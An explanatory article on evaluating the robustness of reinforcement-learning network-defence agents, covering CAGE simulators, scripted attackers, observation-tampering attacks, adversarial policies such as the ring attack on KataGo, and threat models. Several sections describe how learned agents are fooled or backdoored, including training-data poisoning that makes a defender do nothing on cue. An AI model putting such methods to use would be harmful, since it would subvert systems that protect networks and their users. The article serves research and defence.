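# How well is the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents tested in network security?

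## What is being tested, and what does "robust" mean here?

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to respond to intrusions on a computer network without waiting for a human operator. The agents take ordinary security measures, such as isolating a machine, stopping a malicious process or reinstalling a server. Many organisations already automate some of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules triggered by known attack signatures. Researchers hope that agents can instead learn how to respond through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found no autonomous defence system in operational use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in the preprint *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, still knew of no production defender that had learned its responses through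 reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence that such agents could work therefore comes from simulators and small test networks, where the attacker is a program that the researchers chose.

### One episode of CAGE 2

CAGE 2 is a public challenge that many researchers use to train and compare defenders. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries, released it in 2022. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the set-up. A learned agent, the defender, protects a factory's network of 13 hosts in three subnets. Five user machines sit in one subnet, three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine in another, and three operational hosts and a critical operational server in the last. Firewalls between the subnets force the attacker to go through the enterprise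 servers to reach the operational one. (The simulators call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent.)

An episode begins with the attacker in control of one user machine, User0, from which the defender can never evict it. The attacker then follows a fixed sequence of steps. It looks for other machines in the subnet, scans one for running services, exploits a weakness in a service, and gains root privileges (full administrative control) on that machine. It repeats these steps from machine to machine until it controls the operational server, where it can disrupt the factory's work.

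At every step the defender picks one action. *Analyse* inspects a host closely. *Remove* throws the attacker off a host, but fails if the attacker already has root there. *Restore* returns the host to a clean state whatever the attacker's privileges, but incurs a penalty. The defender can also place a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. A decoy takes one step to set up, and the attacker usually needs at least two to see through it. There are eight kinds of decoy, so each of the 13 hosts offers 11 actions. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) adds two actions that need no target, for a total of 2 + 13 × 11 = 145.

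After each step the defender receives a reward, a number that is never above zero:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender used Restore) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server)

The "− 1" in the first bracket leaves User0 out of the penalty. Suppose the attacker has root on User0, one other user machine, one enterprise server and the operational server, and disrupts the operational server. The reward for that step is −0.1 − 2 − 10 = −12.1. Restoring a user machine subtracts 1 point from the reward, as much as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten steps. An agent that considered only the next reward would often leave the machine alone and lose far more later, when the attacker used it to reach the servers. The problem therefore needs a method that evaluates whole sequences of actions.

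The *state* is the true condition of the network, including which hosts the attacker controls and with what privileges. The *observation* is what the defender sees. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the agent observes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, so the best possible return in CAGE 2 is zero. During training, the agent plays many episodes while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher returns. The algorithm usually discounts later rewards, maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. CAGE 2 scores are undiscounted sums.

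The textbook model behind these methods, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In network defence, the agent cannot see the full state. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state and a network contains many such devices, so any defender has to rely on a small summary. In CAGE 2 the summary is 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four record whether the host shows no suspicious activity, a scan or an exploit. The other two give the attacker's level of access, which may be "unknown". In MiniCAGE, a fast re-implementation of CAGE 2, 5 per cent of exploits also fail to appear in the defender's next observation.

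Theorists call this condition partial observability. Two different states can produce the same observation, so a good defender needs some memory of what it saw earlier. Many published agents lack this memory. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found that 20 clearly treated a partially observable problem as if the agent saw everything. Another 20 had lesser faults of the same kind.

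### The simulators and the attackers they ship

CAGE 2 and the other challenges in the CAGE series run on CybORG, a simulator that Australian defence scientists built. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) fixed a number of bugs in the CAGE 2 version and wrote MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. They compared the two simulators by running six pairings of attacker and defender for 500 episodes in each, and the rewards matched closely. MiniCAGE also lets researchers train attackers, which the original challenge was not designed for.

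The fourth challenge, documented in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, is much more elaborate. Five defenders share a military network whose size changes from episode to episode. Simulated users work on the hosts, set off false alerts about 1 per cent of the time, and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. Actions take time, with a Restore lasting five steps. The defenders lose points mainly when users cannot do their work, so a defender that shuts everything down scores badly.

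Other groups have built their own simulators. Yawning Titan, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is simpler than CAGE 2 and reduces the network to a graph of nodes with vulnerability scores. In Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, the learning agent is normally the attacker. In an extension, C-CyberBattleSim, the agent chooses a machine to attack from, a machine to attack, a vulnerability and the outcome it wants (*POMDP Formulation*). CyberWheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, trains defenders. FARLAND, which Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) built at MITRE and the US National Security Agency, differs from these simulators in including attackers that target the learned defender itself by manipulating what it observes or learns. Molina-Markham and colleagues noted that CybORG at that time modelled only conventional intruders.

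Most of the attackers in these systems are scripted, meaning their rules are fixed in advance and do not depend on the defender. CAGE 2 has three such attackers. *B-line* starts with knowledge of the network and follows a predefined list of hosts along the shortest path to the operational server. *Meander* starts with no knowledge of the layout and tries to take every host in a subnet before moving to the next. *Sleep* does nothing and is used to check that the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

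The CAGE 4 attacker is a finite-state machine. It keeps a record of how far it has got on each host and draws its next action from a table of fixed probabilities, which Rice and colleagues print in full:

| Attacker's progress on the chosen host | If it has not yet searched that subnet for hosts | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the host exists | search subnet 50%, noisy service scan 25%, quiet service scan 25% | noisy scan 50%, quiet scan 50% |
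| Has scanned its services | search subnet 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | check for decoys 25%, exploit 75% |
| Has user access | search subnet 50%, raise privileges 50% | raise privileges 100% |
| Has root | search subnet 50%, disrupt operations 25%, degrade services 25% | disrupt 50%, degrade 50% |

Such an attacker does respond to events. According to *Trident* (2026), it remembers the decoys it has detected and leaves them out of later exploits. But its probabilities stay the same however the defender behaves, so it does not adapt to a defender that is slow to restore servers or one that wastes time on user machines. RedSwitch, an attacker described in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), does not adapt to the defender either. It starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps.

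The choice of attacker matters because in reinforcement learning the "environment" is everything outside the learning agent. Hicks and colleagues note that this includes the attacker as well as the hosts and users. A policy trained against B-line therefore learns B-line's habits as if they were fixed features of the network. The CAGE 2 entries show this effect. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the best defenders relied heavily on a single type of decoy against B-line but spread many types across the network against Meander. Several other strong entries trained a separate policy for each known attacker and added a selector to identify which one was present. This is a sensible way to win the challenge, but the selector has no right policy to choose when the attacker is neither B-line nor Meander.

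### Four things called robustness

Papers on these agents use "robust" for at least four different properties. A compromised enterprise server is enough to show how they differ.

Tolerance of noise means that the defender copes with errors nobody planned, such as a sensor missing the exploit on the server or a user's file transfer looking like an attack. CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 both contain some noise like this, so an ordinary score already partly measures tolerance of it.

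Resistance to tampered observations means defending well even when an attacker changes what the defender sees without changing the true state of the network. For example, the attacker may still control the server but have altered the logs so that the four bits show "no activity, no access". Most of the older literature on robust reinforcement learning studied this kind of manipulation, largely outside networks. Tampering differs from noise because the attacker chooses which observations to falsify, and when. A defender that copes with missing a random 5 per cent of exploits may still fail if the attacker chooses which 5 per cent it misses.

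Unfamiliar or optimised attackers behave in ways that training did not prepare the defender for, even though the sensors can be accurate. Such an attacker might reach the server by another route, or make low-effort noise on user machines to keep the defender busy restoring them. An unfamiliar attacker is only new to the defender, whereas an optimised attacker is trained or found by search against that particular defender, and so targets its weak points.

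Resistance to corrupted training concerns attacks before deployment, in which the attacker influences the experience the defender learns from. For instance, the attacker might get the policy to treat a certain pattern of activity on the server as harmless. Security researchers call this "poisoning" and use "evasion" for the manipulation of a finished policy. Molina-Markham and colleagues designed FARLAND to study both.

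Evidence that an agent has one of these properties is weak evidence that it has the others. For example, a policy that performs well despite falsified alerts may fail when an attack takes a new route through the network.

### The usual score and the worst case

Let J(defender, attacker) stand for the expected return when a given defender meets a given attacker, that is, the average over all the chance events in an episode:

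J(defender, attacker) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where T is the number of steps. A benchmark score is an estimate of J for an attacker fixed beforehand. The CAGE 4 score is the mean return over 100 episodes of 500 steps against the finite-state attacker. CAGE 2 used 1,000 episodes against each of its scripted attackers, at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

A security team deploying the defender needs a different quantity. It starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can afford. Among all the attackers that fit the statement, one does this defender the most harm, and game theorists call it the best response. The defender's return against it is the worst-case return:

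worst-case return = minimum of J(defender, attacker) over every attacker the threat model allows

The problem of evaluation is the gap between J against one fixed attacker and the minimum of J over all permitted attackers.

Even two scripted attackers are enough to change which defender looks better. In Kiely and colleagues' results for 100-step episodes, taking the midpoints of the confidence intervals, one entry scored about −13.8 against B-line and −16.6 against Meander, and another scored −11.4 and −19.4. The second entry did better against B-line, but the two are nearly level when their scores against both attackers are averaged, at −15.2 and −15.4. If each entry is judged by its worse result, the first is ahead by almost three points.

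The worse of two results may still not be the worst case, because an untested attacker could lower the defender's score further. Apart from sampling error, tests of this kind can therefore overestimate the defender's worst-case score but not underestimate it. Trying more attackers can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. When a search for a stronger attacker fails, the defender may be robust or the search may have been poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

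The four kinds of robustness enter this expression at different places. J averages over noise. New tactics and tampering with observations both enlarge the set of attackers over which the minimum is taken. Poisoning changes the defender before the first episode starts.

The minimum also depends heavily on how much power the threat model gives the attacker. If the attacker may begin with root on the operational server, every defender will do badly, and we learn little about any of them. A large gap can therefore come from a brittle policy or from a hard situation. To find out which, an experimenter has to run other defenders against the same attacker and see whether any does better.

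## What did robust reinforcement learning test before it reached networks?

Most methods for estimating an agent's worst-case return come from research on video games and simulated robots. In some of that work, the attacker slightly falsifies the agent's observations without changing the environment. In the rest, the attacker acts as a second player in the same environment and doesn't falsify what the agent observes.

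### Small changes to what the agent sees

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, brought the first line of work over from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Their attacker works out how the probability of the agent's preferred action depends on each number in the observation. It then moves every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction makes that action less likely:

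false observation = s − ε × sign(gradient of the preferred action's probability with respect to s)

The result lies inside the *epsilon-ball* around the true state s, which is the set of all observations that differ from s by at most ε in every coordinate:

B(s) = { x : |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The attacker may pick a new point in the ball at every step. In Atari games the observation is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so ε = 3/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to three of its 256 brightness levels. HalfCheetah is a running robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its state is 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds, and researchers usually set ε to 0.15. This kind of ball suits quantities that vary smoothly, but most network alerts don't vary that way.

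The usual formal model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It adds the set B(s) to an ordinary decision process. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a false observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees ŝ and picks an action a from its policy π(a | ŝ).
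4. The world produces the reward and the next state from the true s and the action a.

The threat model is therefore precise. The attacker can change each observation only up to a fixed limit and has no other way to affect the world.

### Why the strongest perturbation is a learning problem

The 2017 attack is designed only to stop the agent from taking its best action at the current step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call such attacks "myopic" in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. A stronger attacker might allow a harmless step because it leads towards a trap.

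To plan ahead, the attacker can treat the trained agent as part of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this idea into a practical attack. The attacker's "action" is the false observation ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state s′ follows with probability

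p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

The false observation ŝ determines the probability of each of the agent's actions, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A large penalty for choosing any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. Once the agent's policy is fixed, only the attacker makes decisions, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The best policy for that process is the strongest possible attacker, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it.

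Zhang and colleagues did this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the most common reinforcement-learning algorithms. A second neural network proposes a change to the observation, the program clips the change to the ball, the agent acts, and the second network learns from the agent's losses. The attacker must be able to run the agent many times but need not see its weights. They call the resulting attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because a learned attacker can fall short of the true optimum.

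They also showed that the weakness does not come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. They computed its best policy exactly, without a neural network, and then let an attacker misreport the agent's position by one square. The attacker could repeatedly steer the agent into a trap. Against a fixed attacker, the agent's problem becomes partially observable, so memory helps. A policy with eight memory states recovered almost the full reward.

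### How each defence fared under the next attack

The 2020 work on the state-adversarial model introduced a defence, SA-PPO, which penalises the agent during training if any observation in the ball around s would lead to a very different choice of action than s would. The same work introduced two stronger attacks. Maximal action difference looks for the observation in the ball that changes the agent's action most. Robust Sarsa first learns how much each action is worth and then pushes the agent towards bad ones.

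Zhang and colleagues followed in 2021 with the learned attacker described above and a defence called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA alternates between updating the attacker with the agent fixed and updating the agent with the attacker fixed. The best version also gave the agent a memory and kept the SA-PPO penalty.

Sun and colleagues then split the attacker into two parts, in an attack called PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor" computes the false observation that pushes it furthest in that direction. The director has much less to learn than an attacker that must design a whole image, because Atari games have at most 18 actions and an image has thousands of pixels. The actor, however, needs to know the agent's weights. Sun and colleagues also trained agents against PA-AD and named this defence PA-ATLA.

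Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided training an attacker at all. Their method, WocaR, works out which actions an attacker could induce in each state by perturbing the observation, and assumes that the worst of them will happen. If A(s′) is the set of actions the attacker can bring about in the next state s′, the worst-case value of an action satisfies

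Q(s, a) = expected [ reward + γ × minimum of Q(s′, a′) over a′ in A(s′) ]

WocaR evaluates future actions as if the attacker chose them from the set A(s′), whereas an ordinary learner assumes it will choose them freely. WocaR trains the policy to keep both this value and the normal one high. It also penalises sensitivity to perturbation more heavily in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

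Liang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on all of these defences. The mean returns on HalfCheetah, where higher is better, were:

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
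| ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 6,215 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 5,969 | 5,850 | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |

The undefended agent kept more than three quarters of its return under random noise but lost all of it to the learned attacker, so testing only with noise would have made it look fairly robust. The difference between the defences also depends on the attack. ATLA beats SA-PPO by about 2,000 points under the learned attacker, but by only 64 under PA-AD. The 64-point lead is much smaller than the variation between episodes, which is itself uncertain. For ATLA under PA-AD, Sun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1,548, while Liang and colleagues report the same mean with a standard deviation of 548.

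Making SA-PPO robust also lowered its score when nobody was attacking, to about half that of the undefended agent. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues tried even stronger penalties. At the strongest setting, the return without any attack fell to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the standard version, and no setting matched ATLA under attack.

The collapse was worse on Ant, a four-legged robot with a 111-number state. Zhang and colleagues had tested ATLA there with six kinds of attack, comprising hundreds of separately trained or tuned attackers, and reported a worst return of 3,765. Later that year, PA-AD reduced it to 220. SA-PPO's return fell from 2,511 to −1,296. PA-AD had access to the agent's weights, which made the search easier, but it was limited to the same ball of perturbations as the earlier attacks. A return of 220 had therefore been possible under the original limits,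 but none of the hundreds of attackers had found it.

The earlier learned attacker also did badly on Atari games. Sun and colleagues tested it against an undefended agent playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and it lowered the score only from 21 to 20. PA-AD, limited to the same tiny changes to the images, lowered it to −21. Both methods can in theory find the strongest attacker, but the earlier one could not learn to attack through images in the training time available, which made an undefended agent look almost perfectly robust.

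Training an agent against one attacker can also leave it exposed to another. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent had a return of 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1,529 under the older learned attacker. When a two-legged robot trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg, Liang and colleagues took this as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. The robot trained with their own method lowered its body instead.

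WocaR has the highest measured worst-case return on HalfCheetah, 4,269, and it needed half as many training steps there as ATLA. But Liang and colleagues tested it with attacks that already existed when they designed it. Every earlier defence also looked strong against the attacks that existed when it was designed, so 4,269 is best read as an upper limit on WocaR's true worst-case return.

### An opponent in the same world

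*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) sorts attacks on a learning agent by whether the attacker corrupts the rewards, the observations or the action commands. An opponent that can influence the agent only through its own moves in the game corrupts none of these signals.

Training an adversarial opponent works in nearly the same way as before. The experimenter freezes the victim's policy, treats it as part of the environment, and trains the other player to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against versions of itself. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker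 won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground and moved its limbs in odd ways, and the runner fell over.

The blocker won by changing what the runner saw, not simply by tripping it. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time. The runner had seen the blocker correctly, but the blocker's postures were so unlike anything in the runner's training that the runner's policy failed. The blocker needed less than 3 per cent as much training as the victims had received.

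These victims were good by the standards of simulated robots, but they had not mastered their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though the adversary is a weak player that human amateurs can beat. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring and then surround that group. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help, and the strategy also worked against other strong Go programs.

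Go is a useful test case because a loss can't be blamed on hidden information or unclear rules. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and was clearly strong on average, yet it lost nearly every game to an otherwise poor player that had trained specifically to beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the weakness, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already trained a version on positions built to show the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues added a version that went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They trained fresh adversaries against each of them:

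| Defence | Wins by the newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on constructed positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks. The new adversaries mostly found other ways to exploit the same ring weakness, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without fixing the underlying mistake. Similarly, on HalfCheetah and Ant, a defence held until someone trained a new attacker against it. These results show that stopping known attackers is poor evidence that a program will withstand new ones. They do not prove that Go programs cannot be made robust, since Tseng and colleagues tried only a few defences.

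*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern in security. It lists three open problems for learned network defence, which are handling very large state spaces, handling very large sets of possible actions, and making agents harder to exploit. It cites Gleave and colleagues on the third. Whether training towards a game-theoretic equilibrium can make agents harder to exploit is a separate question.

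### Bigger tests in 2026

Work in 2026 has focused more on the testing itself, though most of it is still in preprints. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), each group writes its own attack code and follows its own protocol. Reinforcement learning has no widely adopted equivalent of the shared attack and defence toolkits that image classification has had for years. *RoAd-RL* offers a common pipeline that trains an agent, combines it with chosen attacks and defences, and measures the result over several values of ε and several random seeds.

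*ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of how their surroundings behave. It cites a warning from research on image classifiers that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers run the test. It also notes that most earlier attacks show that an agent fails but not which internal part is responsible.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used the largest set of attackers, in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from September. They tested each method against 2,328 attackers on continuous-control tasks, and note that earlier papers had used numbers such as 30, 50 or 216. Older scores should be read with this in mind, because a method that faced 30 attackers has an advantage over an equally robust one that faced 2,328. Even a large set of attackers can miss a weakness,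 though. Hundreds failed to find ATLA's weakness on Ant, and the successful attack needed a better way of searching.

Andam and colleagues also changed how training balances normal performance against robustness. SA-PPO and similar methods add a robustness penalty with a fixed weight that researchers choose by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum acceptable worst-case return. During training, the weight rises when the agent falls below this minimum and drops when the agent meets it. They estimate the worst-case return because computing its true value would require finding the strongest attacker after every update.

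### What can be proved

Every result so far comes from a search for attackers, so the true worst case could be lower than the one found. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no attacker in the ball can do more than a stated amount of harm.

The simplest certificates cover one decision at a time. For a given state, a program computes lower and upper limits on the network's outputs for all observations in the ball. If the agent's preferred action has a value of at least 5 throughout the ball and no other action can exceed 4, no permitted perturbation can change the agent's choice in that state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* uses the action certification rate, the share of steps with such a proof, as a measure of robustness.

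If every state the agent can reach has a proof that the attacker cannot change the action there, the return is safe. A lower rate of certified states is much harder to interpret. At 99 per cent, an episode of 1,000 steps has about ten on which the attacker might change the action, and one of them could lead the agent to uncertified states. Liang and colleagues make this criticism of step-by-step certificates, and add that the methods do not work when actions are continuous, as they are for the simulated robots.

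A bound on the whole return avoids this problem but can be very loose. The 2020 work on the state-adversarial model included one, and Andam and colleagues found an error in its constant. Their corrected version is

return without attack − worst-case return ≤ [2 × R / (1 − γ)²] × D

R is the largest possible absolute reward in a single step, and the returns are discounted. D measures how far the worst attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the states the agent visits. With γ = 0.99, the expression in square brackets equals 20,000 × R. The original constant gives 19,802 × R, so the correction hardly matters in practice at that value.

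The size of the constant matters much more. With γ = 0.99, a discounted return lies between −100 × R and 100 × R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 × R. The bound already equals 200 × R when D is 0.01, so it is informative only if the attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Formulas like this are useful for designing a training penalty, because reducing D reduces the bound, but they rarely guarantee a return high enough to rely on.

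In theory, WocaR's worst-case value is a lower limit on the agent's return under attack, because the calculation includes every action the attacker could induce and some that it could not. In practice, a neural network estimates the value from samples and can be wrong, so the value is not a certificate. Liang and colleagues found that the estimates followed the same trend as the measured returns under PA-AD, which makes them useful during training but does not prove that the limit holds.

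Liang and colleagues also mention two groups that obtained certificates through *randomised smoothing*. The agent adds random noise to its observations before acting on them. A small change by the attacker then has only a limited effect on the distribution of what the agent sees, which limits how far its behaviour can shift. These certificates apply to trained policies, and Liang and colleagues describe the work as mostly theoretical.

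All of these proofs assume a limit on how far the observation may differ from the true state. The blocker lying on the ground and the ring attack on KataGo stay within any such limit, even zero, because the victim always sees the true state. An agent with a perfect certificate against false observations could therefore still lose to either attack.

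## Could a network attacker do what the tests assume?

The strongest attackers in the robot and Atari experiments could falsify every number the agent saw, and PA-AD also needed the agent's weights. A network intruder rarely has that much access. But an intruder can wait a week before acting, or repeat a harmless probe to learn how the defender responds, and the scripted attackers in CAGE 2 do neither.

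### Five parts of a threat model

A threat model for a learned defender must specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, timing and budget. The goal matters because the worst-case return assumes an attacker who wants whatever the defender's reward penalises. In CAGE 2, such an attacker gains as much from provoking ten needless Restores as from disrupting the operational server for one step, but neither would help a thief who wants to copy files and leave unnoticed.

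Knowledge includes the layout of the network, the sensors the defender relies on, and the policy itself. Researchers call an attacker *white-box* if it has the policy's weights, from which it can compute gradients, and *black-box* if it does not. Access means what the attacker can reach, such as hosts, logs, messages between agents, training data or the software used to build the defender. Timing covers whether the attack happens during training or after deployment, and whether the attacker can choose when to act. The budget limits, for instance, how many readings the attacker can falsify at each step or how often it can practise against the defender.

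The table below describes six attackers from tests of network defenders. Three are the active scripted attackers of CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. The fourth comes from a FARLAND experiment that Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) discuss in *Network Defense is Not a Game*. The fifth, from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), falsified what a defender saw during training. The sixth, from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), altered a defender's stored training data.

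| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Timing | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line (CAGE 2) | Disrupt the operational server | Part of the network layout | Root on one user machine at the start | Attacks from the start | Up to 100 steps |
| Meander (CAGE 2) | Disrupt the operational server | Only what it discovers | Root on one user machine at the start | Attacks from the start | Up to 100 steps |
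| Finite-state attacker (CAGE 4) | Disrupt and degrade services | Only what it discovers | Hosts it exploits or enters through phishing | Fixed probabilities | 500 steps |
| Deceptive attacker of Molina-Markham and colleagues | Steal data | Partial view of the network | Its own actions only | During the defender's training | Extra actions must resemble normal use |
| Attacker of Han and colleagues | Take a critical server | 34 or 51 of 100 nodes, not the policy | Readings from selected nodes | During training | Up to four false readings per step |
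| Attacker of Rathbun and colleagues | Make the defender do nothing on cue | Recorded training episodes | Stored observations, actions and rewards | During training, then on cue | 0.5% or 1% of training steps |

B-line's advance knowledge and permanent foothold probably make it stronger than a real attacker, but it is also too weak, because it follows the same path whatever happens. An intruder with a permanent foothold could fail any number of times and learn from each failure.

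The CAGE scripts leave out several other things an ordinary intruder can do. An intruder can test the defender, for example by running a harmless program on a user machine to see how quickly the defender removes it. It can wait for a better moment, create conspicuous activity on user machines while it works quietly on a server, or abandon a route on which the defender keeps restoring hosts. Short episodes also make waiting pointless. An attacker that waited for 80 of the 100 steps in CAGE 2 would have only 20 left to do damage, and nothing it learned about the defender would carry over to the next episode.

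Leaving out such abilities makes a defender look safer than it is, while giving the attacker an impossible ability can make the defender look more vulnerable than it would be to any real attacker. A good score against an overly strong attacker is therefore reassuring, but a bad score may be a poor measure of actual risk.

### How much of the observation can an attacker change?

According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, a software wrapper produces the 52 bits of the CAGE 2 observation by applying rules to the raw data from each host. To change these bits, an intruder must either alter the host data so that the wrapper computes an incorrect observation or break into the defender's software.

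An epsilon-ball poorly describes what the attacker can do. With ε = 0.15, the attacker could turn a 0 into 0.15, a value that the wrapper never produces. The neural network would still process the number and might choose a different action, so the test would score an impossible attack. If the test allows only valid bits, the ball contains only the true observation for every ε below 1. At ε = 1, it contains all 2⁵² combinations of bits, about 4.5 quadrillion.

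A more natural budget for binary data is a number of flipped bits. If the attacker may flip any three, it can produce

52 × 51 × 50 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 22,100

false observations. This budget looks small, but it ignores where the bits come from. An attacker that controls only User0 could hide an exploit on the operational server and invent one on a user machine at the same step. Some of the 22,100 patterns are also meaningless. A host's two activity bits have four possible codes but only three meanings (nothing suspicious, a scan or an exploit), so one code is never used, and a simple check would catch an attacker that produced it.

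If the attacker has root on one host and can alter only that host's four bits, it can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 observations, including the true one. Only 12 of these are valid because of the unused code. If a firewall also records scans and exploits independently, the attacker may be able to falsify only the two access bits, which leaves four possible observations.

| What the attacker may change | Observations it can produce |
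|---|---|
| Every bit by less than 1, valid values only | 1 (the truth) |
| The four bits of one host | At most 16 |
| Exactly three bits, on any hosts | 22,100 |
| All 52 bits | About 4.5 quadrillion |

The foothold gives a better definition of the permitted set. If o is the true observation, then

B(o) = { x : x agrees with o on every host the attacker does not control }

With three hosts under its control, the attacker has at most 16³ = 4,096 possibilities, and the number grows as it takes over more hosts. The state-adversarial model lets the permitted set vary from state to state, so a tester can replace the ball with this set and train an attacker as before. When there are only 16 possibilities, the tester can try them all at a given step, but finding the most damaging sequence still requires planning ahead.

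The attacker can also change other hosts' bits without falsifying anything. If it scans a server, the server's bits correctly report a scan, so an attacker controlling only one machine could make several look suspicious. It can create alarms this way but cannot erase them, so hiding an intrusion requires a different kind of access from distracting the defender.

### Is it realistic to falsify observations?

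Molina-Markham and colleagues argued in their FARLAND paper that much research on attacks against learning agents assumes too much about the attacker. To change a network defender's observations directly, an attacker has to tamper with traffic and logs, which conventional protections such as encryption can prevent. An attacker able to get past those protections would be unlikely to start by fooling the learned defender. The researchers considered two other threats more realistic. In *indirect manipulation*, the attacker misleads the defender through its behavior, even though the sensors report accurately. In *actuator manipulation*, the attacker interferes with the defender's actions. The researchers also expected sophisticated attackers to target the learned component as the rest of the system became more secure.

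Research on reinforcement learning in general has focused on direct tampering. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists changes to observations among the most studied attacks. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents with robustness certificates, defends this focus by arguing that falsifying sensor data is generally easier than manipulating an agent's actions or parameters in real time.

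Whether a network attacker could do what the tests assume depends on which part of the system it controls. Encryption protects a log entry on its way from a host to the defender, but it does not guarantee that the entry is accurate. An attacker with root on the host can stop the logging program or write false entries before they are encrypted. In CAGE 2, the attacker normally gains root on ordinary machines long before it reaches the operational server. At that stage, it can falsify one host's data and still has good reason to deceive the defender.

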